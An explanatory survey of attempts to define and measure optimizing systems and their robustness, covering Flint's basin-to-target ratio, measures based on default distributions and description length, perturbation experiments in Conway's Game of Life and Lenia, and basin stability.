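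Daniel C groups states so that the probabilities of the next group depend, at least approximately, only on the current group and not on the system's earlier history. If each group is also weighted by its phase-space volume, one can derive the second law of thermodynamics for the groups. The condition on probabilities rules out many arbitrary groupings, but more than one grouping may satisfy it.

The commenter who raised the second law against Flint's definition gave the example of a sealed container of soil, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree counts as an optimizing system, a growing mushroom ought to count too. But entropy rises as the mushroom grows, so the atoms can be arranged in more ways that give a container with a grown mushroom than ways that give one with the soil and nutrients to grow it. This makes the target larger than the basin. The commenter thought a different configuration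 space might reflect the sense that a mushroom is more special than dirt, but didn't see a rigorous way to choose one.

Flint's essay discusses a related problem, that any sealed system eventually uses up its power source and decays into a uniform gas. He doesn't consider this very serious, because physicists and computer scientists often study steady states that will not last forever. He suggests that the definition could be refined by assuming an external power source, or by requiring only that the system tend towards its target up to some finite time. *Defining optimization* also allows optimization to be temporary, since trajectories in an ergodic system eventually spread across the whole state space.

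A finite horizon avoids the problem of eventual decay, but not the problem that volume is constant from the first moment under Liouville's theorem. An external power source helps more because the system is then no longer isolated. Another commenter added that the system needs somewhere to send its entropy, and that a system with a ratio of X bits must send out at least X bits. But Flint wanted to analyse complete systems, so that nobody would mistake an inert object for an optimizing system when something outside it was doing the optimizing. Once part of the world is outside the system, the observer has to decide where to draw the boundary.

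### Counts and volumes

When the state space is finite, counting states gives the same result in any coordinates, because renaming the states doesn't change how many there are. But the observer still has to decide which variables to include and which differences make two states distinct.

Counting also fits Flint's description of the square-root program, since he takes its basin to be every number the computer can represent. In the usual 64-bit format, these numbers are much closer together near zero, and about half of the positive ones are below 1. About 2⁶² representable numbers lie between 0 and √27, and 2³³ of these lie within 2⁻²⁰ of √2. The ratio for the main interval is therefore 29.0 bits by counting, compared with 21.4 by length.

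The choice between count and length can determine whether the program works from most of its starts. Near 0 the slope is about −8x, so if the program starts within about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of 0, Flint's stopping threshold of 10⁻⁸ ends it almost at once with a wrong answer. These starts make up less than a billionth of the main interval by length but 97 percent of it by count.

Continuous states can't be counted, but a set of them can be measured by its volume in physical units, and the choice of units cancels out. The analyst still has to choose which quantities to use, such as speed or energy, and how much tolerance to allow around the target.

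Phase-space volume is defined using momentum, which removes the choice between speed and energy. Motion preserves this volume, which gives it a special status in mechanics but also means that no isolated system gets a positive score. An observer therefore has to single out a part of the system or group its states before using the measure. It is also of little help with states such as a bank balance or a program's estimate, which have no natural momentum.

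### Default distributions

Another option is to measure a set of states by its probability under a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if no optimization took place. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* interprets this distribution as someone's beliefs about what will happen if they do nothing or take some default action.

Altair notes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that stretching or shrinking the scale without changing the order of the states leaves their probabilities the same. For example, the chance that an estimate is within the tolerance doesn't depend on whether one writes it as x or x³. But someone still has to choose the distribution, and one that makes all values of x equally likely doesn't make all values of x³ equally likely.

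A default distribution can also keep irrelevant possibilities from affecting the score. If the idle registers would hold zero anyway, their other settings have no probability and add nothing to the score. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics hold in one and break in a different way in each of a vast number of others. If the first outcome ranks highest, simple counting gives an enormous score to anything that happens in the ordinary way, while a sensible default distribution gives it a score close to zero.

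The remaining difficulty is deciding what the default is. Altair considers a rocket that brings samples back to Earth from a distant planet. One could assume nothing about the rocket and treat every location in a volume of space containing both planets as equally likely. Or one could spread the probability over all outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or over all orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The more one assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival becomes and the lower its score. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization.

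The alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Meaning and agency* (2023), argues that building the default requires knowing where the agent is. He uses an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict the arrival but not the turns. One might measure the friend's optimization by comparing the result with a drive on which the friend turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route arrives in time, random turns succeed once in 3¹⁰ drives and the friend scores 15.8 bits.

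But the visitor does not believe that the friend is driving at random. The visitor cannot predict the turns but still expects the car to arrive in time. If the visitor is 95 percent sure of this, the score is only 0.07 bits. To get the higher number, the visitor has to forget that the friend is a capable driver while remembering everything else about the city. Demski accepts that this is often easy in practice, but he suspects that a general procedure for it would need some kind of agency detector. In that case, the measure could be used to check a judgement that something is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

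One commenter replied that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. The commenter also suggested comparing the observed trajectory with the average over every trajectory the system could take, a method inspired by Flint's work. Demski answered that Flint makes no such comparison, but agreed that Flint's approach avoids having to remove the agent. The basin-to-target ratio also avoids this, because it is calculated from the dynamics of the whole system. However, both the ratio and the average over trajectories would still require a measure on the state space.

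Demski's alternative uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Roughly, the observer regards something as an agent with a certain goal if the observer, pursuing that goal, would copy its choice after learning what it was. This test gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to rank agents by whether the observer would still follow one after hearing from another, but a commenter found a counterexample with three agents, in which the observer prefers Z to Y and Y to X but does not always follow Z over X.

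A more general worry is that if the score measures surprise, it depends on what the observer knows. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that a person who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up. The algorithm would then not count as an optimizer to its author, and an observer who knew everything would find no optimizers at all.

Altair replied that Yudkowsky's measure is meant to be relative to a prior that assumes no optimizer is present, and that the observer doesn't have to believe this prior. Someone who knows about the optimizer will be less surprised by what it does. He defines optimization separately, as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. The number of bits measures how much optimization has occurred, much as length measures how big an object is without defining what an object is.

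Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose an observer thinks the room would have only a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. If the observer were more certain that the room would stay untidy, and put the chance at one in 4,096, the score would be 12 bits. Being more certain about the robot would not change the score.

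This answers the objection in its simple form, because knowledge can raise a score as well as lower it. But one critic replied that an observer who knows everything knows that the robot does tidy the room, so the untidy room exists only in the observer's imagination. Another argued that choosing the default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a distribution that reflects this already contains most of the information the measure was supposed to provide.

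The participant with the robot suggested a controlled experiment instead, setting up the untidy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens. This replaces an imagined alternative with a real one. Estimating a chance of one in 2,048 would take thousands of runs without the robot, but the result would not depend on anyone's beliefs about a single room. The experiment does require an optimizer that can be removed. Flint's tree has no separate part that does the optimizing, so it is unclear what the run without an optimizer would contain.

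### Description length

Some researchers hope to remove the dependence on an observer by measuring how hard a state is to describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a state is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A register of 64 zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most 64-bit patterns have no description much shorter than the pattern itself.

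Daniel C explains the appeal of complexity with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door. The demon has to record information about the molecules, so the free space in its memory limits how much more sorting it can do. An outsider's beliefs about the memory's contents don't change how much space is free, but if the contents follow a pattern, the demon can compress them to free some. Complexity captures this because it is a property of the state itself, whereas ordinary entropy requires a probability distribution.

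Altair applies the idea to optimization in *Draft: Detecting optimization*. Twenty heads in a row are strong evidence against a fair coin, although a fair coin is equally unlikely to produce any other exact sequence of twenty tosses. He explains that the heads are evidence because a short program or a simple mechanism can produce them. The same is true of a sequence that follows the binary digits of π, which few people would recognize. Altair proposes treating every program as a possible explanation and giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. He expects optimizing processes to aim for states that are easy to describe, because a process that contains a representation of its goal has to fit that representation into one part of the system. Dingle and Hutter (2026) give some theoretical support for this in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, where they argue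 that the extremes of an optimization problem are, under certain circumstances, more likely to have low complexity.

Complexity can be turned into a score in at least two ways, and they can give opposite results. One way gives each state of complexity K a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and uses the total weight of a set as its size in the basin-to-target ratio. Another scores a system by how much the complexity of its state falls. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair favoured the fall in complexity as an objective sign of optimization, though he was still working out the mathematics. Suppose one program sets a 64-bit register with random contents to all zeros, and another sets it to a fixed but irregular pattern. The weighted ratio is higher for the program that writes the irregular pattern, because that pattern has less weight, but complexity falls more under the program that writes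 zeros.

| Final contents of the register | Ratio by counting | Ratio with description-length weights | Fall in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 64 bits | a few bits | nearly 64 bits |
| A fixed irregular pattern | 64 bits | about 64 bits | about 0 bits |

Description-length weights nearly eliminate the problem of idle registers, because "all zeros" is easy to describe and even a million cleared registers add at most a few dozen bits. But they also give a low score to any system that reaches a simple target, the kind Altair expects optimizers to have. Scoring by the fall in complexity instead gives such systems a high score, but it brings back the problem of idle registers in full, because clearing k random registers lowers the complexity by about k bits.

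Both methods depend on the programming language. Descriptions in two languages differ in length by no more than the size of a program that translates between them, which is a fixed number of bits however large the state is. Daniel C cites an argument that the difference is small for any realistic pair of computers. A difference that small may not matter for a gas with trillions of molecules, but the counter's scores span only a few bits, and even a short translator would be longer than that. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every state, so researchers would have to estimate it. They would also have to decide how to group the states and encode each group as a string of bits.

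### Comparisons under different measures

Comparisons between systems on the same state space depend less on these choices than the scores themselves do. If two systems both clear the same idle registers, both scores rise by k bits, so the difference between the scores is unchanged.

For the square-root program with both roots as its target, reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 1.64 bits when one measures length in x and 4.9 bits when one measures it in x³. The size of the advantage depends on the scale, but the version with the smaller step scores higher on both.

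If the target is +√2 alone, the choice of measure can even change which step size scores higher. With a step of 0.01, trajectories that start between −6.79 and −5.20 change sign and reach +√2. With a step of 0.001, they go to −√2. The smaller step still scores higher when basins are measured by length. But if a distribution puts 90 percent of its probability between −6.79 and −5.20 and the rest between 0 and √27, the larger step reaches +√2 from practically every start and the smaller step from only a tenth of them, so the larger step scores 3.32 bits more.

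No such reversal is possible when the target is both roots, because the basin for the larger step lies inside the basin for the smaller one. In general, if system A's basin contains system B's, and A's target is the same as B's or lies inside it, then A's ratio is at least as high as B's under every measure that gives these sets finite, positive sizes. The capped bottle scores zero under all such measures because its basin and target are the same set. When neither basin contains the other, as with the two step sizes and the single target +√2, the comparison can depend on the measure.

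## Which perturbations a system tolerates, and how large

The basin-to-target ratio compares the sizes of two sets, but it takes no account of where the system is within its basin or how close the edge is. Flint's two questions about robustness, along how many dimensions one can push a system and how far, are both about the same set. If the system is in state x and a push adds d to that state, the tolerated perturbations are

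{d : x + d is in the basin}.

This is the basin with every state measured from x, so the set shifts as the system moves.

Suppose the square-root program has settled on +√2 with a step size of 0.01, and only that root counts as the target. It tolerates any push between −1.41 and 3.78. If the estimate has only reached 1, the limits are −1 and 4.20. The program also tolerates some larger pushes, because its basin has separate pieces further out, so no single distance describes how far one can push it. A push of −2 from √2 takes the estimate to −0.59, and the program then settles on −√2. A push of −7 from √2 takes it to −5.59, but the next step overshoots to 0.94, and the program then returns to +√2.

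Flint says this program tolerates changes to its current estimate but to nothing else in the computer's memory. For a system with several variables, the dimensions along which it tolerates changes can depend on how the observer describes it.

### How the count depends on the axes

An elastic cord connects two carts on parallel tracks and pulls them level, but it snaps if one cart gets a metre or more ahead of the other. If x and y are their positions in metres, the target is x = y and the basin is |x − y| < 1. If both carts start at 0, the system tolerates moving either cart alone, but only by less than a metre.

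The same carts look different if the observer turns the axes by 45 degrees and uses the variables

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

The basin is now |v| < 0.71, with no condition on u. Pushing the system along u moves both carts by the same amount, which never stretches the cord, so the system tolerates a push of any size along that axis. The number of dimensions with unlimited tolerance has risen from zero to one, although the carts and the cord have not changed.

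Counting only the dimensions that tolerate a push of at least a certain size still gives a result that depends on the choice of axes. With a threshold of 0.8 metres, both of the original axes qualify, but only one of the rotated axes does. A very low threshold doesn't help, because the count is then just the number of variables. Any state inside this basin has a small region of the basin all around it, so the system tolerates a small enough push in every direction.

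One count that does not change under rotation is the dimension of the largest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that passes through the current state and stays inside the basin. For the carts this is always one, because the line along which they move together stays in the basin. But this count includes only directions in which the system tolerates perturbations of any size. Flint holds that every basin has a finite extent, so all the systems he has in mind would score zero.

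Testing one axis at a time also misses failures that only combined perturbations cause. The cord holds if someone moves one cart forward by 0.9 metres or the other back by 0.9 metres, but it snaps if they do both.

A commenter on Flint's essay described a program that is an extreme case of this problem. It runs thousands of identical copies of a hill-climbing algorithm, which improves a solution step by step, and halts if any copy differs from the rest. It therefore tolerates a change only if the same change is made to every copy. But if nobody interferes, it finds the same solution as an ordinary hill-climber. The commenter worried that Flint's definition would not count the program as an optimizing system, and that a powerful optimizer arising inside a trained AI system could go unnoticed in the same way.

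In systems with many variables, the size of the push a system tolerates may vary greatly with direction. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the physicist Yuanzhao Zhang and the mathematician Steven Strogatz studied a ring of oscillators that can settle into many collective states. They argue that the basins in such systems resemble octopuses, with most of the volume in the tentacles. The system would return to the same state after a long push along a tentacle, but a shorter push across it could move the system into another basin.

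### What robustness adds to the basin

The basin already determines which single pushes a system tolerates, so the reader who called the words "despite perturbations" redundant was right about single pushes. A separate measure of robustness has to measure something other than tolerance of them.

Whether a system tolerates a series of pushes depends on how fast it recovers as well as on its basin. From √2, the square-root program tolerates a push of 3, which takes the estimate to 4.41. If someone adds 3 twice before the program takes a step, the estimate reaches 7.41, which is outside the basin, and then grows without limit. If the program takes one step between the two pushes, the estimate falls from 4.41 to 1.33, and the program tolerates the second push too.

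A measure of robustness could also cover changes to the rule of motion. When the program's estimate is close to √2, it still converges if the step size changes to any value above 0 and below 0.125. At larger step sizes, each step overshoots the root by more than the last. The permitted range is narrower when the estimate is further away. At an estimate of 3, the step size has to be below 0.071 for the program to reach either root, because a larger one puts 3 outside the basin. Flipping a single bit can make the step size negative, and the program then goes uphill, so that the estimate moves to 0 or grows without limit.

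The step size is also stored in memory, so the state can include both the estimate and the step size. Changing the step size is then another push to the state, and the basin is a region of a plane. But the basin-to-target ratio would not be higher for a program that works with a wider range of step sizes. The program never changes its step size, so the target has to include every step size that works, and a wider range enlarges the target along with the basin. This kind of tolerance therefore has to be measured separately.

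A third use for a measure of robustness is to specify which perturbations matter. In Flint's self-driving car example, changes in the car's position count no more heavily towards the basin than changes in its code. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give each kind of perturbation, for example based on how likely it is or whether an opponent would choose it.

### Altair's proposals

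Altair considers several ways to do this in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*. He takes a system that has moved a long way up an ordering from its starting state, and asks how much of that starting state one could change before the result stopped being impressive. Changing every variable in every possible way would bring back the entire state space, so he wants a more limited set of changes.

Perturbing one variable can have a far larger effect than perturbing another. Flipping the bit that stores a minus sign in a machine's goal may destroy all the optimization. Moving one particle on the other side of the world has almost no effect, unless the particle becomes a cosmic ray that later flips a bit in the machine's memory.

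His most concrete proposal uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours out of eight becomes live, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps sending out gliders.

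Altair proposed putting a glider gun on an otherwise empty board, flipping one cell, running the board for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders. After doing this for every cell, he would plot how many flips caused a loss of each size. He had not done the calculation, but he expected most flips to eliminate either none or nearly all of the gliders. A more gradual spread of losses would mean that the gun fails more gracefully.

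The Game of Life doesn't require choosing axes, because its board is already divided into cells of one kind. However, the share of flips that are harmless depends on how much of the board one includes. A live cell alone in an empty area dies at the next step, so including more empty space makes any pattern look more robust.

For continuous variables, Altair suggests calculating how quickly the optimization score changes as each variable changes, then sorting the variables by these rates, which together form a gradient. He is not sure that comparing the rates is meaningful, since a particle's position and momentum have different units. Even if both variables are positions, measuring one in metres instead of kilometres makes its rate a thousand times smaller.

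A gradient also describes only the effect of very small perturbations. If the square-root program runs until it settles, it gives the same answer whether it starts at 1 or 5.1, so the gradient of the final result is zero at both, even though 5.1 is only about 0.1 from the edge of the main interval.

Altair has a different reservation about measuring robustness by the size of the gradient. People care about robustness because they don't know what will happen, so he would rather start with a probability distribution over states and look at the average and spread of the results. With so many variables to consider, he doubts there is a single intuitive measure of robustness for optimizing systems.

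He also suggests using fragility to find the part of a system that does the optimizing. If changing certain cells on a Life board ruins the result, the optimizer is probably in those cells. But changing an empty area could also ruin the result by creating a glider that later hits the optimizer, even though the empty area isn't part of it. Some optimization has no such location. Altair says that if any one square mile of the Earth's surface were destroyed, the surrounding life would fill it in again, though a larger area would take longer to recover.

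### Robust patterns in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) formally defines Flint's idea of robustness. The Game of Life suits this purpose because it is deterministic and has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, since both consist of the same kind of cells.

They define a pattern as a state of the whole infinite board. A finite pattern p, which has finitely many live cells, represents the agent, and another pattern c, called the context, represents its surroundings. A mask marks the cells that belong to the agent, usually the live cells of p and a border one cell wide. Instantiating p in c means copying p into the marked cells and c into all the others. They write the resulting board as c(p).

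A property P is a set of boards, and it plays the part of Flint's target set. A run achieves P if it reaches a board in P at some step. For a set of contexts C,

p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.

The basin of attraction of p for P is then the largest set C within which p is robust for P. Unlike the basin in the earlier sections, it contains surroundings, not complete states. The agent starts intact in every case, so the basin doesn't show whether the agent tolerates changes to its own cells.

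Their main example is an eater, a pattern that can absorb a glider and then return to its original shape. Let p be the eater, let P contain only the board with the eater alone, and let c be a board with one glider heading for the eater along a suitable line. The eater absorbs the glider and recovers, so the run achieves P. If C contains only contexts of this kind, the eater is robust for P within C. A glider on a distant line flies past and never disappears, so that context is not in the basin, even though the eater is undamaged.

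In the first version of the example, an eater could deal with any spaceship (a moving pattern) travelling towards it. A reader pointed out that the glider has to be on a particular diagonal, and that the basin contains much more than gliders, because many other patterns die out without help. Krakovna and Kumar corrected both points. An eater also needs enough time between gliders to recover its shape.

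They compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley. They compare a hypothetical "mobile eater", which would move around the board consuming other patterns, to the ball with the robot. A block, a square of four live cells, is compared to the bottle cap, and a glider to a satellite, which moves into a different orbit after a push and has no tendency to return. They count neither the block nor the glider as an optimizing system.

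The definition can also be used in reverse, by fixing C and finding the smallest P for which the pattern is robust, called the pattern's minimal property. If C consists of 1,000 different arrangements of motionless patterns that don't touch a block, each leads to a different final board, so the minimal property has 1,000 members. If C consists of 1,000 boards that an eater can clear, the minimal property has one member. The base-2 logarithm of the size of C divided by the size of the minimal property is 0 bits for the block and about 10 bits for the eater.

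This calculation counts boards, but Krakovna and Kumar leave the measure of size open for both C and P. They mention counting the boards in a set, averaging the number of live cells per board or the area those cells occupy, and using description length, but they don't consider any of these clearly correct. Counting is a problem when the board is infinite. One commenter noted that a pattern called Eater 2 can absorb gliders on four neighbouring lines. It seems more robust than an eater that covers only one line, but both have infinitely many contexts because a glider could start at any distance along a line. If the glider has to start within 1,000 cells, Eater 2 has four times as many contexts, or 2 bits more.

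Another difficulty is that every finite pattern tolerates many changes that never affect it. Krakovna and Kumar at first listed the empty board as an optimizing system because it becomes empty again after someone adds a few cells that cannot survive, but they withdrew the example when they realized that any finite pattern tolerates such additions in its empty areas. A commenter preferred to accept the result and separate the board into independent systems. If a lone cell dies far from an eater, before either could affect the other, one can study the two separately.

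Contexts represent perturbations that arise within the Life board, such as a glider that will hit the agent in 50 steps. Krakovna and Kumar call these embedded perturbations, as opposed to external ones, in which someone outside the board stops the run and changes some cells. Their definition covers only embedded perturbations. In the discussion of the essay, one of them said that probably not every external perturbation has an embedded equivalent. For example, some Life boards have no possible predecessor, so an outsider could create one at any step, but no starting context could lead to it.

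The definition also implies a possible conflict between robustness and Flint's grading by retargetability, because a pattern that is easy to retarget may be less robust. For example, one can change the goal of a computer built from Life patterns by changing a few cells of its input. A context that sends gliders into that input could make the same change and prevent the computer from reaching its original target.

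### Experiments with Life patterns

The simplest experiment is to flip one cell at a time. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) did this in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* for the nine patterns that most often remain when a random board settles. For each pattern, they counted the cells whose flip changes the final result.

| Pattern | Live cells | Single flips that change the final result |
|---|---|---|
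| Blinker | 3 | 25 |
| Tub | 4 | 25 |
| Block | 4 | 28 |
| Glider | 5 | 32, averaged over its two forms |
| Boat | 5 | 33 |
| Beehive | 6 | 38 |
| Ship | 6 | 41 |
| Loaf | 7 | 43 |
| Pond | 8 | 52 |

The block shows how much the kind of change matters. Removing one of its four cells leaves a gap with three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. All 28 harmful flips add a live cell. Twelve of them touch the block, and the other 16 are one cell further away, close enough to create a new live cell in between.

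By this count the block is much more robust than the pond, but the pond is larger and so has more nearby cells where a flip could do harm. Measured as a share of cells, the two patterns are almost equally fragile. In the square that extends two cells beyond the pattern on each side, the harmful flips make up 28 of 36 cells (78 percent) for the block and 52 of 64 (81 percent) for the pond.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas also studied repeated flips, which in their model are so rare that the board nearly always settles before the next one. They looked for an "immortal" pattern, or a set of patterns that successive single flips could never lead out of. On square boards from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 cells, with opposite edges joined, they traced every pattern they could reach from a block through successive flips. They found no immortal patterns apart from the empty board. A pattern may recover from many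 of the possible flips and still eventually disappear, because one harmful flip is enough to destroy it.

In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed many self-maintaining patterns by adding or removing one or two live cells, and found that resilience is rare. They scored each result on whether it was identical to the original, whether it was larger, and how much the two overlapped. Motionless patterns that ranked high on one score seldom ranked high on the others, and none was the most resilient to more than one type of change. These results support Altair's doubt about a single measure, even for patterns this simple. Symmetry did not make patterns more resilient, but patterns with about half of their cells live seemed to do better.

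The most exhaustive test is in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014), where Beer set out to find every disturbance from the immediately surrounding cells that a glider can survive. He took the term "cognitive domain" from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used it for all the interactions a living system can take part in without losing its identity. The term corresponds closely to the set of tolerated perturbations and has nothing to do with thinking in the ordinary sense.

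As a glider moves, it alternates between two forms, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Each form has 24 cells immediately around it, which can be set live or dead in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways. Beer tried all of them on both forms, with the rest of the board empty, and checked whether a glider of either form, facing any direction, was present one step later.

The wedge survived 72,440 of the settings and the rocket 22,496, so 99.57 percent of the settings destroyed the wedge and 99.87 percent destroyed the rocket. The same glider therefore tolerates about three times as many settings at one step as at the next. These percentages weight every setting equally, and a typical setting has about 12 of the 24 cells live, which is far more crowded than the surroundings of a glider on a mostly empty board.

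The figures also depend on what counts as the same glider. Of the 72,440 settings that the wedge survives, 43,008 reverse its direction of travel. If the target includes the original direction, the wedge tolerates only 29,432. If the wedge must be exactly where it would have been without the disturbance, only 8,320 remain, or 0.05 percent of all settings. Krakovna and Kumar's comparison with a satellite uses a similarly strict standard, while Beer's main count uses the loosest.

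A glider that survives one step may not survive for long, because the added cells stay on the board and keep interacting with it. Beer let each of the wedge's 72,440 survivors run on without further interference.

| Survived to | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 72,440 |
| Step 2 | 4,458 |
| Step 5 | 2,362 |
| Beyond step 10 | 2,241 |

About 97 percent of the disturbances that looked tolerable after one step had destroyed the glider by the end of this test. The number of tolerated disturbances then levels off, so testing for ten steps gives a much better estimate of the tolerated set than testing for one.

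Beer's first test kept the cells beyond the glider's immediate surroundings empty. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, also varied the next ring of cells, which gives 78 cells in all and 2⁷⁸ configurations. They derived the counts from how each cell of a glider depends on its neighbours, so they didn't need to simulate every configuration. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ configurations have a glider at the centre, and it persists to the next step in about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of them, or one in 786. The glider survives less often than in the first test because the outer ring can now interfere too.

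Other experiments change the rule by which the system evolves. In Life, all cells normally update at once. In *Perturbing the topology of the Game of Life increases its robustness*, Fates (2004) studied versions in which they don't, and found that altering the links between neighbouring cells makes Life less sensitive to the change in timing. One kind of perturbation can therefore increase a system's tolerance of another.

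The rule also determines how robust a pattern can be. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) describes a motionless 6-by-6-cell pattern under a rule in which dead cells become live with exactly two live neighbours and live cells survive with two to five. The paper calls the pattern indestructible because no perturbation can destroy it, including collisions with gliders. But this depends on which perturbations are allowed, since an outside intervention that set every cell on the board to dead would remove the pattern permanently. The rule never creates a live cell on an empty board.

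### Masked cells in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous relative of Life in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell's value rises or falls according to a weighted average of the values around it. Some starting arrangements form compact shapes that travel across the grid like gliders. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these patterns (O2u, K4s, K6s and S1s).

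They perturbed the patterns by masking parts of the grid rather than changing cell values. They left the masked cells out of the weighted averages and rescaled the remaining weights to compensate, so a mask changes the rule of motion for nearby cells. Setting the masked cells to zero would have been a different test, because zeros still lower the average.

To decide whether a pattern had recovered, Cool and colleagues sorted its cell values from highest to lowest and compared the list with a typical one for the undisturbed pattern. This comparison ignores position and direction of travel. They recorded 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern to see how much its list normally varies, and required the disturbed pattern to return to that range for five steps on average. They counted a pattern as dead if almost nothing was left on the grid. The remaining patterns grew without limit or turned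 into something else.

They first placed each pattern in ten environments with different arrangements of masked regions. Each pattern started from the centre in each of 360 directions and ran for 2,000 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs across all patterns. On average, O2u survived longest and S1s shortest. All the patterns except S1s tended to turn away from masked regions, although nobody had designed them to. The authors named this tendency "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, but attribute it to the same dynamics that maintain a pattern's shape.

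They then placed a permanent mask of 3 by 3 cells at each point of a pattern's body in turn. The results varied sharply with the pattern and the mask's location.

| Pattern | Where a small mask did the most damage |
|---|---|
| O2u | lethal in a thin zone at the centre of the front edge, widening into the core |
| K4s | lethal at a few scattered points, with quick recovery at the core and rear |
| K6s | lethal nowhere, though some masks on its axis of symmetry made it grow without limit or change form |
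| S1s | lethal along most of the front |

The masks were all the same size, so saying how large a perturbation one of these patterns tolerates means little without also saying where it is applied. S1s could survive a mask in some places, but it is most fragile at its front, which meets obstacles first. This explains its poor results in the ten environments.

When a pattern recovered, it regained its shape but not always its direction. Masks on one side made it turn towards the other side, and the masks that caused the largest turns were next to the lethal ones. Large turns occurred only when the pattern recovered slowly and became badly distorted while recovering, although many slow recoveries involved little turning. Cool and colleagues take this as a sign that the disturbance had pushed the pattern close to the edge of its basin.

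A Lenia pattern that changes direction after a perturbation counts as fully recovered, because the pattern is the same whichever way it faces. Similarly, the two carts tolerate any push that moves both equally, because their target requires only that they be level, not that they be in a particular place. If the target also fixed the carts' location or the Lenia pattern's direction, these perturbations would no longer count as tolerated. A broader target makes a system look more robust, but it also lowers the basin-to-target ratio if the basin stays the same.

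Cool and colleagues tested only one kind of mask at one size on each pattern's body, so K6s might not survive larger masks or changes to its cell values. They use the term "cognitive basin" for the part of a basin that one type of perturbation can reach. A map of the whole basin would show every perturbation a pattern could survive, but Lenia has far too many possible states to test them all.

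## Random perturbations and the share a system survives

Mapping a whole basin is impractical for most systems with more than a few variables, including Lenia. Estimating the share of random perturbations a system survives is much easier. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) proposed this share as a measure of stability and called it basin stability. Calculating it requires choosing a probability distribution over the states in which a perturbation might leave the system. Basin stability is the probability that a state drawn from this distribution lies in the basin.

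*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) says the distribution should reflect what we know about which perturbations are relevant and how likely they are. Researchers often make every state in some bounded region equally likely. For the square-root program with a step size of 0.01 and +√2 as its only target, the result depends heavily on the region chosen.

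| Range of uniform draws | Basin stability |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.5 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.36 |

The first range lies entirely inside the basin. In the second, positive starts reach +√2 and negative ones reach −√2. The third contains the whole basin, whose length of 7.21 is 36 percent of the range. Wider ranges add only failures, so the share falls to 0.036 for draws between −100 and 100 and approaches zero as the range grows. If pushes instead follow a bell curve centred on √2 with a standard deviation of 1, the program survives 92 percent of them.

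Alvares and Banerjee (2023), in *A Probabilistic Distance-Based Stability Quantifier for Complex Dynamical Systems*, object to this dependence on a region chosen in advance. They suggest drawing states from within a distance d of the attractor and finding the smallest d at which the share of successes drops below a fixed tolerance. For the program and a tolerance of 0.9, that distance is 1.77. The result doesn't depend on the region if the region is large enough, but it does depend on the tolerance and the distance measure.

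Basin stability does not account for the size of the target. If one uses the same distribution to measure the basin and the target, basin stability is the numerator of the basin-to-target ratio. Accepting any estimate within 2⁻¹⁰ of √2, instead of 2⁻²⁰, lowers the program's ratio by 10 bits but leaves its basin stability unchanged. Flint's capped bottle has a ratio of 0 bits, but its basin stability is 1 if nothing worse than shaking disturbs it.

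Basin stability can distinguish Flint's ball in a valley from the same ball with a robot, provided the state includes barriers and the robot's memory, because the distribution can cover several kinds of perturbation. Suppose 70 percent of perturbations move the ball, 25 percent put a barrier in its way and 5 percent corrupt the robot's critical memory. The ball alone survives 75 percent of them, since it has no memory to corrupt, and the ball with the robot survives 95 percent. If 5 percent were barriers and 25 percent were memory faults, the ball alone would survive 95 percent and the ball with the robot 75 percent.

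### What linear stability misses

Menck and colleagues introduced basin stability to complement the traditional method, linear stability analysis. Linear analysis approximates the rule of motion near a resting state and calculates how fast a tiny deviation grows or shrinks. It gives no information about large deviations.

Their first example is a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. C is the share of land with forest cover. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain, so in a dry area the forest can grow only if C is above a critical threshold. The model is

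dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC if C is above the threshold, and −xC if it is below,

where r is the rate at which trees spread and x is the rate at which they die. The forest settles at C = 1 − x/r, and the alternative is a savanna with C = 0. Small deviations from the forest state change at the rate x − r, which is negative and does not involve the threshold.

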